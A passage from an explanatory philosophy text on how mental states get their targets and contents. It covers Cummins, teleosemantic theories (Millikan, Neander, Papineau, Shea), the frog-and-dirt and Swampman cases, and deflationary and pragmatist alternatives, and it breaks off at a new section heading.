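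Millikan's review contains the materials for a reply. She asks what makes a representation correct or incorrect once we know its target. The matrix of P3 has pieces in four of its entries, and in P2 the same four pieces stand on four squares. Suppose that a rule for reading the matrix may assign its entries to the squares of the board in any way, as long as each entry gets its own square. Some of these rules send the four pieces to exactly the squares they occupy in P2. The 60 empty entries can then go to the remaining squares in any order, so the number of such rules is

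60 × 59 × 58 × … × 1 ≈ 8 × 10⁸¹.

Under every one of these rules, the matrix represents P2 correctly and the program has made no error. We could require neighbouring entries to stand for neighbouring squares, which would leave only eight rules for reading any matrix, one for each rotation or reflection of the board. But we would still have to explain what makes neighbours matter and what determines which of the eight rules applies.

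In the program, the routines that read the matrix settle the question by treating the first number as the row and the second as the column. Millikan thinks the same holds in general. On her view, the producer's function is to make structures its consumer can read, and the consumer's rule for reading them helps determine their content. She finds it peculiar that, on Cummins's theory, a representation could be correct even if it were upside down for its user and the user broke down when trying to follow it.

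Galileo's diagram doesn't answer this objection, because he had already decided what the lengths stood for and lacked only a technique. The chess matrix shows how much both sides could accept. In P2, the row and column numbers add up to 8 for the bishop and 10 for Black's king. Both sums are even, so the two pieces stand on squares of the same colour. A correct matrix of P2 would show this even if no routine ever checked it, and a later version of the program could use it. But the matrix shows this only under the rule the existing routines use to read rows and columns. So the content of a representation can go beyond what a system currently does with it and still depend on how the system reads it.

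### Is the theory circular?

An intender is a mechanism whose function is to *represent* a certain thing. A naturalistic theory can't use "represent" without explaining it, so Cummins seems to have assumed the aboutness he set out to explain. He admits that, given how he introduces intenders, the claim that they determine targets is equivalent to the claim that a representation's target depends on its representational function.

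Cummins's answer depends on keeping the theory of content separate from the theory of targets. If representing P2 means sharing its structure, then an intender for the position after M is a mechanism whose function is to produce something with that position's structure. This description uses the terms "function" and "structure" but not "represent". According to Millikan, Cummins proposes to explain the function with a naturalistic theory such as her own, which appeals to what selection favoured a mechanism for doing.

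This avoids a circular definition only if there is a definite fact about whether two things share a structure, and Millikan's objection suggests that there isn't one until a reader's rule is in place. The theory also still needs a natural fact that gives a mechanism one target rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this question from the question of what gives a state its content, and says that theories based on biological function have mainly addressed content. Cummins thinks some proponents of these theories have unknowingly explained targets instead. Dretske proposed a formula in 1986 in which a state's function is to indicate the condition of some particular thing, and Cummins thinks this is closer to a definition of the state's target than of its content.

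If selection is to determine targets, Cummins's own argument about the frog raises a problem for him. Selection that can't settle whether the content is flies or specks may be no better at settling which is the target. Cummins can partly avoid this problem, because a target can be much less specific than a content. The frog's visual system might have the function of representing whatever is in front of the frog, and a fly there is the same target whether we call it a fly or a speck. But the scene in front of the frog also correlates with the image on its retina, and this reply doesn't explain why the function concerns the scene rather than the image. The distality problem therefore returns as a problem about intenders. Cummins half expected this kind of result. He says that starting from error may only move the problem, as squeezing a balloon may only make it bulge in a new place.

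The chess machine's programmer settled the target when she decided what the variable CURRENT_POSITION would hold and wrote the routines that look it up. The variable's name doesn't set the target, since the machine would play exactly as before if she renamed it X17. But nobody designed a brain or wrote down what its mechanisms should represent. Cummins treats which intenders people have as an empirical question, and says that nobody really knows which ones are innate or how they are organised.

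## Can selection, learning or use supply the target?

The chess machine's programmer gave the variable CURRENT_POSITION its target by deciding what it was for. Hearts are for pumping blood, even though nobody decided that. Many philosophers think that brain states get their targets the way hearts get their functions. On this view, called *teleosemantics*, a state is about whatever it is supposed to track or guide behaviour towards, and natural selection or learning explains why it is supposed to do so.

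Its proponents write mostly about content. They ask which condition in the world makes a state correct, so they have to determine whether a frog's visual state should match its prey, the light or the image on its retina. Cummins's account of intenders does not settle that part of the target problem.

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both effects are regular, but only the pumping helps to explain why there are hearts. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring with similar hearts, and the noise made no difference. The philosopher Karen Neander built a definition on this idea in 1991. In simplified form, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes to this:

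A part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for that part.

This is a *selected-effect function*. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because the damage doesn't change what earlier hearts did. Even regular failure doesn't remove a function. Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising eggs is still what they are for. A theory of representation needs this feature, since a state must be able to misrepresent its target and still be about it. The phrase "supposed to" only summarises a history, and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

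Learning can create functions within one lifetime. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a child who claps, sees a parent smile and learns to clap again. The smiles explain why the child still claps, so the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whether or not clapping ever helped anyone's ancestors.

Dretske used a history of this kind in 1988. Suppose an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light indicates a peanut on the right. The light sets off an internal state, and this state comes to control the reaching because it correlates with the peanut. According to Dretske, that correlation gives the state its content. This seems to avoid Fodor's objection about the aeroplane that appears during training. Any time the light came on without a peanut, the animal got nothing for reaching, so those occasions don't help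 explain why it kept reaching.

An effect can keep its own cause going without being a function. Shea mentions a leaky gas hose that poisons everyone who comes near enough to mend it. The leak continues because it poisons people, but poisoning people isn't its function. A theory of function therefore has to list the kinds of history that can make an effect a function, such as natural selection and learning from feedback.

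### The frog and the speck of dirt

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a state, R, and its motor system responds to R by making the frog snap. Most of the things that trigger R are flies. If a speck of dirt blows past and triggers R, the frog snaps at the dirt. Has R misrepresented the dirt?

Millikan starts from the consumer, which here is the motor system that catches prey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies her theory to the frog roughly as follows:

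1. The prey-catching system has the function of providing food, because earlier systems of this type provided food and selection preserved them for it.
2. We look at the past occasions on which those systems succeeded in the usual way.
3. We ask what R had to correspond to on those occasions for the success to come about. The answer is food, at the place and time at which R occurred.

So the content of R is that there is frog food here now, and R misrepresents the dirt. R only has to have matched food often enough for frogs to benefit, whereas Dretske's definition of information required R to make the presence of food certain. Millikan also has an answer to the distality problem, because neither light nor a pattern on the retina can feed a frog.

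A system of this kind may often be wrong, like the one in Cummins's field mouse. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm mostly in response to clouds and aeroplanes. The alarm is still about eagles, because only real eagles made it worth having.

A fly feeds a frog only if there is oxygen to breathe, but R isn't about oxygen. Several interpreters of Millikan argue that this is because the oxygen is there whether or not R occurs, and only conditions specific to R belong in its content. Infected flies raise a harder problem. If only healthy flies did frogs any good, the content of R might be that there is *healthy* food here. Millikan answers that the visual system would then need the function of producing states that match such a specific condition, and that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infection. This may not be enough,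 because if most flies are healthy, a small dark shape is evidence of healthy food in much the same way as it is evidence of food.

Papineau raises a similar difficulty about what happens after the catch. Catching a fly helps only if the frog swallows it, swallowing helps only if the frog digests it, and so on up to reproduction. So R could equally be about something to fill the stomach, or a source of nutrients. To choose among these contents, Papineau appeals to a part's *specific function*, the most immediate effect that the part is supposed to have as a component of a larger system. A heart's specific function is to pump. If oxygen doesn't reach the muscles, the heart may still have pumped as it should, because the lungs may have failed. Similarly, the prey-catching system has performed its function once it has caught an insect, whatever the stomach does next. R belongs to this system,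 so its content is that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

In 2003 Papineau had argued that the content of R was indeterminate, because R could equally well belong to a larger system for filling the stomach or for digesting prey. He later decided that R comes into the analysis only when we divide the prey-catching system itself into parts.

Neander's own theory starts from the producer. On her view, a visual system has the function of *responding* to certain things, meaning that they cause it to do something. Selection can favour only responses that animals make, and a frog's visual system responds to size, shade and movement, never to how nutritious a thing is. Selection therefore favoured the system for producing R in response to small, dark, moving things, and this is what R represents. The speck of dirt is small, dark and moving, so R is correct.

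Neander's theory still allows for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. The theory also needs a rule to exclude the light from the content, because the frog responds to both the light and the object. According to Neander, selection favoured the response to the light because it was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

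### Seeing red

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a story in 1992 to show a problem with theories that start from the consumer. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, and their only enemies are the snorf, which hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a new brain state. Red things trigger this state, which makes the kimu approach them. These kimu climb a hill each morning to look at the red sunrise, so they avoid the snorf and the mutation spreads.

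Approaching red things helped the kimu only by taking them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, then, the state represents the absence of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this incredible, because the kimu would walk straight up to a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. On Neander's theory the state represents red, as Pietroski thinks it should.

Papineau replies that the objection gets its force from details missing from the story. We imagine that the kimu have ordinary vision, which they could use to find apples or avoid blood. If they did, the state would have to match redness for all these activities to succeed, so it would also represent red on a theory that starts from the consumer. If the state only keeps the kimu away from the snorf, it is less strange to say that it represents safety. This seems right, and it suggests that the two approaches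 may disagree less about animals that put each state to many uses. But it doesn't settle the case of the frog, since Papineau describes the frog's visual channels as serving separate, specialised behaviours.

### Shea's account, step by step

Shea combines function with the correlations and structural matches that failed to fix a target on their own. He explains the account with a toy machine that moves along a line. Suppose there is a power source at the 5-metre mark. The machine has four internal components:

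- *r* registers its position.
- *t* holds a fixed value, here 5.
- *δ* is the difference, *t* − *r*.
- *a* depends on *δ* and drives the wheels.

If the machine starts at 2 metres, *δ* is 5 − 2 = 3, and the machine moves forward until *δ* reaches zero at the power source. If someone pushes it to 9 metres, *δ* becomes 5 − 9 = −4 and the machine comes back.

An outcome is *robust* if a system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. Reaching the 5-metre mark is robust because the machine gets there from many starting points and after many kinds of push. A constantly shaking ball might also reach the bottom of a crater from many starting points, but it doesn't adjust its behaviour to suit its circumstances, so the outcome doesn't count as robust.

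An outcome is *stabilised* if its past effects help to explain why the system still produces it. Shea allows three sources of stabilisation: natural selection, learning from feedback, and the survival of an individual organism. For example, a bacterium that changes direction when it meets a harmful chemical has survived to do so again partly because it did so before. To bring learning into the toy case, Shea supposes that *t* at first changes at random, so the machine heads for one place after another. When it happens to reach the power source, it recharges, and this fixes the value of *t*. From then on, the machine goes to the power source because going there once recharged it.

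Shea calls an outcome that is both robust and stabilised a *task function*. He also counts robust outcomes that someone designed a system to produce, but sets these aside when explaining where content first comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.

The next step is to find which relations between the components and the world the machine can exploit. *r* correlates with the machine's position, *t* with the location of the power source, and *δ* with the distance between them. But *r* also correlates with the activity of the machine's sensor. If a lamp shines from one end of the workbench, *r* correlates with brightness too.

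Shea selects among these correlations by asking which ones explain, without help from a further correlation, how the machine performs its task. He calls the information they carry *unmediated explanatory information*. We could explain the machine's arrival by saying that *r* correlates with brightness, but only if we added that brightness correlates with position. The correlation with position needs no such addition, so *r* represents position. The distality problem is hard for theories based on correlation alone because *r* may correlate better with the sensor's activity than with position. By Shea's test, *r* still represents position, because the sensor's activity matters to the task only because it correlates with position.

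The account also explains failure. Suppose a fault makes *r* read 2 metres too high. At position *x*, the machine now computes

*δ* = 5 − (*x* + 2) = 3 − *x*,

which is zero at 3 metres. The machine stops 2 metres short of the power source because *r* misrepresents where it is.

To find the relevant correlation, Shea suggests asking which one would improve performance most if it were stronger, though this test is fallible. Making *r* follow the machine's position more closely would improve performance more than making it follow the sensor more closely, because the sensor is an imperfect guide to position.

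The firing of certain cells in a frog's retina correlates with both little black things and nutritious flying objects. The correlation with little black things helps explain how frogs fed themselves, but only together with the fact that such things are often nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it directly, so on Shea's account the firing represents nutritious flying objects.

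### A map in a rat's head

Shea uses rats to show how a structural correspondence can do the same job. A *place cell* in a rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation and memory, fires when the rat is at a particular spot in its enclosure. That alone is only a correlation, but cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another. When a rat pauses, its place cells often fire in sequences that match the route it is about to take.

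Shea thinks the evidence suggests that rats plan their routes this way. For simplicity, he supposes that several sequences leading to food run in the rat's brain and that the rat follows the shortest. If one sequence involves six cells and another nine, the rat takes the route with six. This gets the rat to the food efficiently because cells that activate one another correspond to places that are close together. The rat has learned to reach the food, so getting there is a task function, and the match between co-activation and closeness helps explain how it succeeds. Shea concludes that the co-activation of two cells represents that two places are near each other.

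Shea requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal relation and that the external relation matter to the system's task. These requirements exclude most of the matches Newman's recipe produces.

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. We can define a relation that puts the three calls in the same order, but no monkey's response depends on that relation, so it doesn't represent relative height. Function therefore explains why some relations count as representing something and others don't, which resemblance alone did not explain.

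### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and the molecules forming, by chance, an exact copy of him called Swampman. Swampman talks as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But nothing selected Swampman's eyes or brain for anything, so most teleosemantic theories imply that he has no perceptions of his surroundings and no beliefs about them, which most people find hard to accept.

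One reply is that our intuitions about Swampman are wrong. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water is impossible, since water is H₂O. Millikan and Neander say something similar about Swampman. They accept that such a creature could appear, but deny that he would have thoughts, even if we can imagine him having them.

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau prefers a different reply. He thinks that teleosemantics is a claim about what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, and that it could survive even if an imaginary Swampman had thoughts. He accepts that the theory would be false if a Swampman really appeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Schulte's objection that even the possibility of a thinking Swampman is incompatible with reducing representation to functions of this kind. The objection seems strong, because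 if representation could exist without the history, it is hard to see how it could be nothing more than a product of that history.

The Swampman case also raises Stich's worry about ordinary animals again. A perfect copy of a brain in the same surroundings would cause the same movements, so it is unclear why an explanation of present behaviour should mention the past.

Papineau starts from the point, illustrated earlier by the walker's map, that representation explains why behaviour succeeds as well as why it occurs. He then compares representations to watches. We could define a watch as any portable object that keeps time, whatever its origin, but every actual watch has a designer, and understanding how one works requires asking what its parts are for. He thinks dropping history from the definition would gain nothing. This shows that history is a good guide to content, but someone could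 accept all this and still deny that content *depends* on history.

Shea has a more direct argument. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has just assembled in a swamp. One reaches for grapes, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At the moment of their creation, he argues, neither is getting it right or wrong in any substantial sense, so content has no success or failure to explain. Over time, the first monkey eats, survives and learns from the results, so grasping grapes becomes one of its task functions. On Shea's account, Swampman would have no content at first but would soon begin to acquire it. This is easier to accept than a theory on which only evolutionary history counts, which would deny him content even after a long life.

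Bence Nanay has proposed a theory that instead defines functions by what *would* help an animal survive, which would give Swampman functions from the start. Shea objects that almost anything an animal does would help it in some circumstances, so the theory would assign far too many functions. He also argues that a future benefit can't explain why the animal behaves as it does now.

### Quarks and toothpicks

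It is fairly easy to see how selection could give an animal states about food or predators, but much harder to see how it could give anyone a thought about quarks. Quarks are everywhere, so their presence never determined which of our ancestors survived. Thoughts about tomorrow are also hard to explain, because tomorrow doesn't cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, which never benefited anyone's ancestors.

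Millikan's reply begins with simpler cases. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism for matching its colour to whatever the animal is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on a brown branch, its colour derives the function of matching the branch from this mechanism, even if no chameleon has ever been that exact shade of brown.

A honeybee's dance works in the same way. Its direction and length guide other bees to nectar. In Shea's example, two seconds of vertical waggling might mean that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. If the distance is proportional to the time, 2.3 seconds means 460 metres, even if no bee has ever waggled for exactly that long, because selection favoured the whole system of dances and the bees' way of responding to it.

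Papineau extends this to human thought. Probably nobody had thought that "old tables make good toothpicks" until he wrote it, but the thought combines familiar concepts in a familiar way. The concepts still need functions of their own. Papineau suggests that these functions might come from learning, which preserves some ways of responding and discards others, or from ways of thinking that children pick up from their parents and that help those who have them.

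How precisely selection determines what a learned state is about depends on how specific the learning mechanism is. If babies have a mechanism for recognising individual people by their faces, then what a baby learns from its father's face has the function of tracking its father. But much human learning comes from mechanisms that detect patterns of any kind. Shea imagines someone who learns to recognise the song of a loon, a diving bird. The mechanism's function of finding useful patterns doesn't determine whether the new state is about loons, this particular loon or a pattern of sound. Feedback can give the state a more definite function once the person acts on it and learns from the results.

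No naturalistic theory yet explains how we think about quarks or democracy. Shea doesn't claim that his does, and he restricts it mostly to states below the level of beliefs and desires, such as those that guide a reaching hand. The functional answer is most convincing for these states, because we can often say what the task is and check whether the animal succeeds.

### Fly, food or speck?

The four theories still disagree about the frog:

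| Theory | What fixes the content of R | Content of R | Is R wrong about the dirt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the prey-catching system needed in order to feed the frog | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau | What ensures that the prey-catching system does its specific job | A flying insect | Yes |
| Neander | What selection favoured the visual system for responding to | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
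| Shea | The correlation that explains success directly | A nutritious flying object | Yes |

The theories in the table all have ways to choose between flies and specks, even in Fodor's case where the two always occur together. Neander pressed a more serious difficulty, which remains even when they don't. She imagined a population of antelopes in which selection favoured a new form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them live on higher ground, which gave them better grazing, which improved their health. Every step helped to explain why selection favoured the new form, so every step has some claim to be its function. Similarly, the frog's visual system detected small dark things, which let the frog catch them, which fed it. The history includes all these stages, so each theory needs a principle beyond the history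 itself to pick out one.

Some philosophers combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar proposes that R represents small, dark, moving food. Others accept that there may be no single answer. Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness, and Shea accepts some of it in his toy machine, where *t* might represent the location of a power source or of somewhere worth reaching. This matters little, because the machine never encounters one without the other. But frogs do encounter small, dark, moving things that aren't food, such as windblown dirt, and whether R is then in error depends on which theory we choose.

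Part of the disagreement is about what we want to explain. Neander argues that scientists who study vision need states that represent visible features such as size and movement, because they want to know how the visual system sorts what it receives. Someone who wants to know why a frog went hungry after snapping all day would find a state that represents food more useful. Both descriptions are true of the frog, and both concern things its visual system does because of selection.

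Different kinds of history can also favour different tasks in the same animal. Shea mentions a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres in its brain. Learning has made the stimulation a task function of the rat, although it does not help the rat survive and is an evolutionary disadvantage.

In the earlier example, an insect's neuron fires faster as the insect walks away from its nest, until a motor circuit turns it around. Correlation couldn't determine whether the neuron is about distance, steps or energy spent, but a functional theory may be able to. If the insect's ancestors survived because they turned around while they could still find the nest, the neuron is about distance, and the number of steps matters only because more steps take an insect further away. If they survived because they saved enough energy for the journey back, it is about energy. Nobody, including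 the insects, had to intend either result. But perhaps some insects that walked too far got lost and others starved. Then the circuit is for both keeping the insect near its nest and saving its energy, and what the neuron is about depends on which of these we call its task.

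## Can a state represent without any fact that fixes its target?

If an insect's neuron is about distance or energy depending on which we call its task, perhaps no fact about the insect settles which it is about. Some philosophers accept this for every state in every brain. Others think that simple animals have targets, but that their internal states have no content about those targets that could be true or false. Both views need an account of error. If a frog snaps at a speck of dirt with no scientist around, they must explain whether its visual state is wrong and, if so, what makes it wrong.

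### One sum, many subjects

The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, accepts that brains contain vehicles of representation but denies that any natural relation is enough to determine what they are about. She starts with a device that adds. Suppose it is a circuit whose output voltage is always the sum of its two input voltages. Describing it as an adder takes two mappings:

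1. The *realization function* sorts the circuit's physical states into the types that matter to how it works. All voltages close to 2 volts, for example, might count as one type, which we can label "2".
2. The *interpretation function* pairs each type with a number, so that the type labelled "2" stands for the number two.

When the inputs are in the states for 2 and 3, they cause the output to go into the state for 5, and the same pattern holds for other pairs of numbers. Egan thinks the types of state and their causal roles are real whether or not anyone observes them. The states stand for something only under an interpretation.

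Numbers are still a long way from flies. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* discusses a model of reaching in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of an object. Suppose the hand is 10 cm to the right of some fixed point and 20 cm in front of it, and a cup is 40 cm to the right and 60 cm in front. Then

(40, 60) − (10, 20) = (30, 40),

and the hand has to travel √(30² + 40²) = 50 cm. As Egan points out, a mariner who knows where her ship and a buried treasure lie in relation to her home port could do the same subtraction. With kilometres in place of centimetres, our figures would send her on a voyage of 50 km. Nothing in the subtraction concerns hands or ships.

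Egan calls the numbers and vectors *mathematical content*, and the hand, the cup and the treasure *cognitive content*. Of the two, only mathematical content belongs to the theory proper, which also describes the vehicles, the steps of the computation, and facts about the surroundings, such as which outside conditions normally go with which internal states. She thinks this is enough to explain why an animal succeeds or fails at a task. Cognitive content belongs to a *gloss*, which theorists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they set out to explain.

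The choice of gloss depends partly on convenience. Egan imagines a visual mechanism whose states vary with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism responds to shadows, which helps creatures there to see. A textbook for Earth says that the mechanism represents edges. A textbook for both planets could say that it represents "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would find this tiresome. The theory of how the mechanism works is the same in either book. Egan also thinks that whether scientists say the frog's visual state represents a fly or a small dark moving thing depends on what they want to explain, and she sees no further question about which description is right.

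The linguist Noam Chomsky goes further and drops the interpretation. On his view, a "representation" in a theory of vision is only an internal structure with a certain role and isn't a representation *of* anything. Egan objects that intelligent systems have many kinds of states between input and output, and that Chomsky would have to count too many of them as representations.

A common complaint about Egan's view is that it doesn't fit what scientists do. William Bechtel argues that researchers who study place cells are trying to find out what the cells represent, which makes content a goal of the research rather than a comment on it. Egan replies that the real achievement was discovering which conditions make a cell fire and how its firing affects behaviour. She thinks that calling the firing a representation of a place can guide researchers early on, but adds nothing of theoretical significance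 once they know these facts. Her account seems to describe place cells fairly, but it succeeds partly because everyone already agrees that the rat is finding its way around.

In the swamp, the frog's circuits perform the same computation on the dirt as they would on a fly. Egan allows for misrepresentation only relative to a task, which she takes from whatever ability the theorist wants to explain. If the task is to catch flies, the state misrepresents the dirt. If there is also a fact about what the frog's task is, as Shea believes, that fact can help fix the target without any theorist. If there is no such fact, the theorist's purposes help fix it instead, at least for cognitive content. But Egan says that we could interpret a system as representing share prices only if its states kept track of the market, so the theorist can choose only among the things that the states track.

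A theorist's purposes are themselves about things. A scientist who wants to know how frogs catch flies is thinking about flies, and if her thought is about flies only under someone else's gloss, we can ask the same question about that person's thought. Egan says that much more needs to be said about how the contents in a gloss relate to the contents of people's thoughts, but she goes no further. That is reasonable for an account of cognitive neuroscience, but it doesn't solve the target problem for the scientist's own thoughts.

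### The broker and the drinks machine

Dennett holds that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable as a believer. His best argument is meant to show that, despite how this sounds, the frog's mistakes don't depend on an observer. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. They watch a stockbroker order some shares and correctly predict each movement of her fingers. But she could have placed the same order in countless other ways, and Martians who followed only the particles would miss what these have in common. The pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, though only someone who thinks of her as wanting the shares can see it.

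The frog's behaviour also has a pattern whether or not anyone observes it. We can predict that the frog will snap at the dirt by supposing that it wants food and wrongly believes there is food in front of it. But we can predict the same snap by supposing that it wants small, dark, moving things and rightly believes there is one in front of it.

Dennett thinks that when natural selection leaves open what a brain state is about, no deeper fact settles the question. In 1987 he described an American drinks machine that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Some worthless metal discs also produce Q, and these are errors. The owners then move the machine to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight produces Q as well. If they install it there to take the local coin, that coin now produces Q correctly and a quarter produces it by mistake, even though nothing inside the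 machine has changed. Dennett thinks that brains are in the same position, with natural selection in place of the owners.

A defender of teleosemantics can accept almost all of this. The owners' reason for installing the machine is a fact about its history, and that fact makes accepting a quarter a mistake in Panama. The defender and Dennett disagree mainly about how often history leaves the question open. Dennett's approach is also more informative about whole animals than about their parts. We can predict that a frog will snap without knowing which of its internal states, if any, is about flies.

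### Is a computation in the eye of the beholder?

John Searle thinks that conscious thoughts are about things in their own right, but that the states of a computer are about something only for the people who use it. In 1980 he imagined sitting in a room and following English rules for handling Chinese characters. His answers might satisfy Chinese speakers outside, but he wouldn't understand any of the Chinese. In the early 1990s he added that whether something is a computer depends on an observer. He claimed that the molecules in his wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the structure of a word-processing program, so under some interpretation the wall is running that program.

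This is Newman's objection applied to programs instead of the physical world. A causal condition blocks its simplest version. In Egan's adder, the states for 2 and 3 *cause* the state for 5, and inputs of 4 and 5 would have caused the state for 9. A mapping that fits only what the wall's molecules actually did doesn't specify what they would have done with a different input.

A smaller difficulty survives. Suppose an electronic gate puts out 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and otherwise puts out 0 volts:

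| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

If 5 volts stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes "and". If 0 volts stands for "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the gate computes "or". The gate's causal behavior is the same on both readings, so the choice of function looks like part of the interpretation. This is awkward for Egan, because she places the mathematical function in the theory proper.

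The gate would not be a problem for Richmond's view in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*. He imagines someone who finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. Thinking of its circuits as representing truth values helps her, even if they don't really represent them, because she can use what she knows about logic to model what causes what inside the machine. Richmond makes the same point about the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of heavenly bodies. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, in terms of the moon's uneven motion, and this tells them how the part should move if their model is right. He concludes that philosophers should ask what talk of representation does for neuroscience, and can leave aside what representation is. That may well be the better question about neuroscience, but answering it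 would not resolve the case of the frog.

Searle holds that the frog can be wrong with no observer present if it has conscious perceptions. On his view, a state deep in its visual system that could never become conscious isn't about anything, and so can't be mistaken. Searle therefore still relies on a fact that fixes the target, and he places it in consciousness, which he regards as a biological product of the brain. But his account doesn't explain what makes a conscious perception a perception of a fly, and it rules out most of the states that neuroscientists call representations.

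### Saltshakers and cities

Pragmatists about representation take their best cases from models. *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* (Pesonen, 2026) gives the example of someone at a table who uses a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show the relative positions of Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda. The pepper mill represents Kaunas while she uses it that way, and it would be silly to ask whether it *really* does. It helps if a guest can work out from the arrangement that Kaunas is on the way from Vilnius to Klaipėda. On this view, almost anything can represent anything, as long as it lets a user draw conclusions that are good enough for some purpose. Even very inaccurate models can do this.

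Here the user fixes the target by announcing it. A brain can't do the same for its own states, because deciding that a state will stand for Kaunas already takes a thought about Kaunas. To avoid this problem, Pesonen replaces the announcement with what an animal does in pursuit of its goals. As the animal deals with a situation, it learns a model of what its actions lead to. Its brain picks a model that suits the available cues, uses it to predict what will happen next, and checks the predictions against what the animal observes. A mismatch is an error, and if errors persist, the brain switches to another model or learns a new one.

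This requires no interpreter. If the frog's brain predicts food and its tongue brings back grit, the mismatch occurs inside the frog. But some mistakes never produce a mismatch. When Cummins's field mouse takes a crow for a hawk and runs to its hole, it presumably expects to be safe there, and it is. Pesonen could say that the mouse's model was adequate and that adequacy is all we should ask for, but then we can no longer say the mouse was wrong about the bird.

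On this account, the animal's purposes, not the theorist's, help fix the target. The account therefore needs to explain what makes safety a goal of the mouse, and here Pesonen appeals to learning from reward. Pesonen also says that the account needn't conflict with teleosemantics if teleosemanticists stop insisting on a single determinate content. This seems right, and it makes the view less of an alternative to theories of function than the saltshaker example makes it seem.

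### Targets without content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree that the frog's visual state has a target but deny that it has any content. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) attributes to them the view that simple minds respond to things without representing them as being any particular way, and that content arrives only with social practices such as making claims.

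Their main argument is that correlation and function together aren't enough to make a state true or false. Smoke varies with fire, but smoke isn't true or false. If natural selection gives a nerve cell the function of varying with flies, the cell is supposed to vary with flies and can fail to do so. But a heart can also fail to pump blood without representing anything falsely.

Hutto and Myin also argue that content presents its object in a particular way, as in the earlier example of someone who thinks of one party in two ways. Philosophers call this *intensionality*. Selection favoured frogs that caught certain objects, but Hutto and Myin think nothing in biology specifies whether a frog represents those objects as flies or as food.

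Hutto and Myin still need a fact that fixes the target. Without some standard that the frog's response can fail to meet, there would be only behaviour, and Mann and Pain report that Hutto and Myin take this standard from biological function. So the frog in the swamp can get something wrong even when nobody is watching, but its error is like an archer's miss rather than a false statement. Hutto and Myin therefore don't have to choose between "fly" and "food" where these are the same objects. But they still have to say whether dirt is among the things the response is for, and Millikan and Neander give opposite answers to that question.

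Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory explains content by starting from a sender and a receiver that evolved together, not by adding a function to a correlation. The receiver's behaviour determines what each signal should match. A bee's dance, for example, is true if there is nectar where it sends the other bees, and false if there isn't. If a confused bee dances by accident and there happens to be nectar in the place its dance indicates, the dance is true by luck. Mann and Pain consider it a strength of the theory that it allows for this. It also weakens the comparison with the heart, because a heart can fail without there being a condition elsewhere that it should have matched.

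Mann and Pain also discuss a case from John Haugeland, in which birds have evolved a detector that stops them from eating yellow butterflies, because most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow. Red and green stripes also set it off, although striped butterflies are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argues that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every normal bird responds this way and there are biological grounds for criticising an individual only by comparison with its species. He thinks that real error requires a commitment to how objects must behave. Mann and Pain answer that he hasn't shown that such a commitment isn't itself a product of function. A follower of Millikan could add that the detector's function is to keep birds from being poisoned, so its response to a harmless striped butterfly is a false alarm even if every bird in the species responds the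 same way. This would be an error about whether the butterfly is poisonous, but Haugeland was looking for an error about its colour.

Mann and Pain deny that teleosemantics has to explain intensionality. They point out that Millikan has her own account of how someone can think of the same thing twice without realising it, and that it doesn't use ways of presenting an object. They suspect that without the demand for intensionality, the dispute would be merely verbal, since both sides agree about how the frog works and about the function of its parts.

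Hutto and Myin also object that even if internal states had content, that content would not help explain behavior. In *Representation and mental representation*, Rupert (2018) replies by building on Dretske's account of learning. Suppose a farmer has an internal state that represents cows and makes her fetch a milking stool. Each time the state fires, its physical properties cause her movements. But learning connected the state to the stool rather than to a saddle because of the state's past relation to cows. The relation that gives the state its content therefore also explains why the state has this effect.

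### Does every theory assume what it has to explain?

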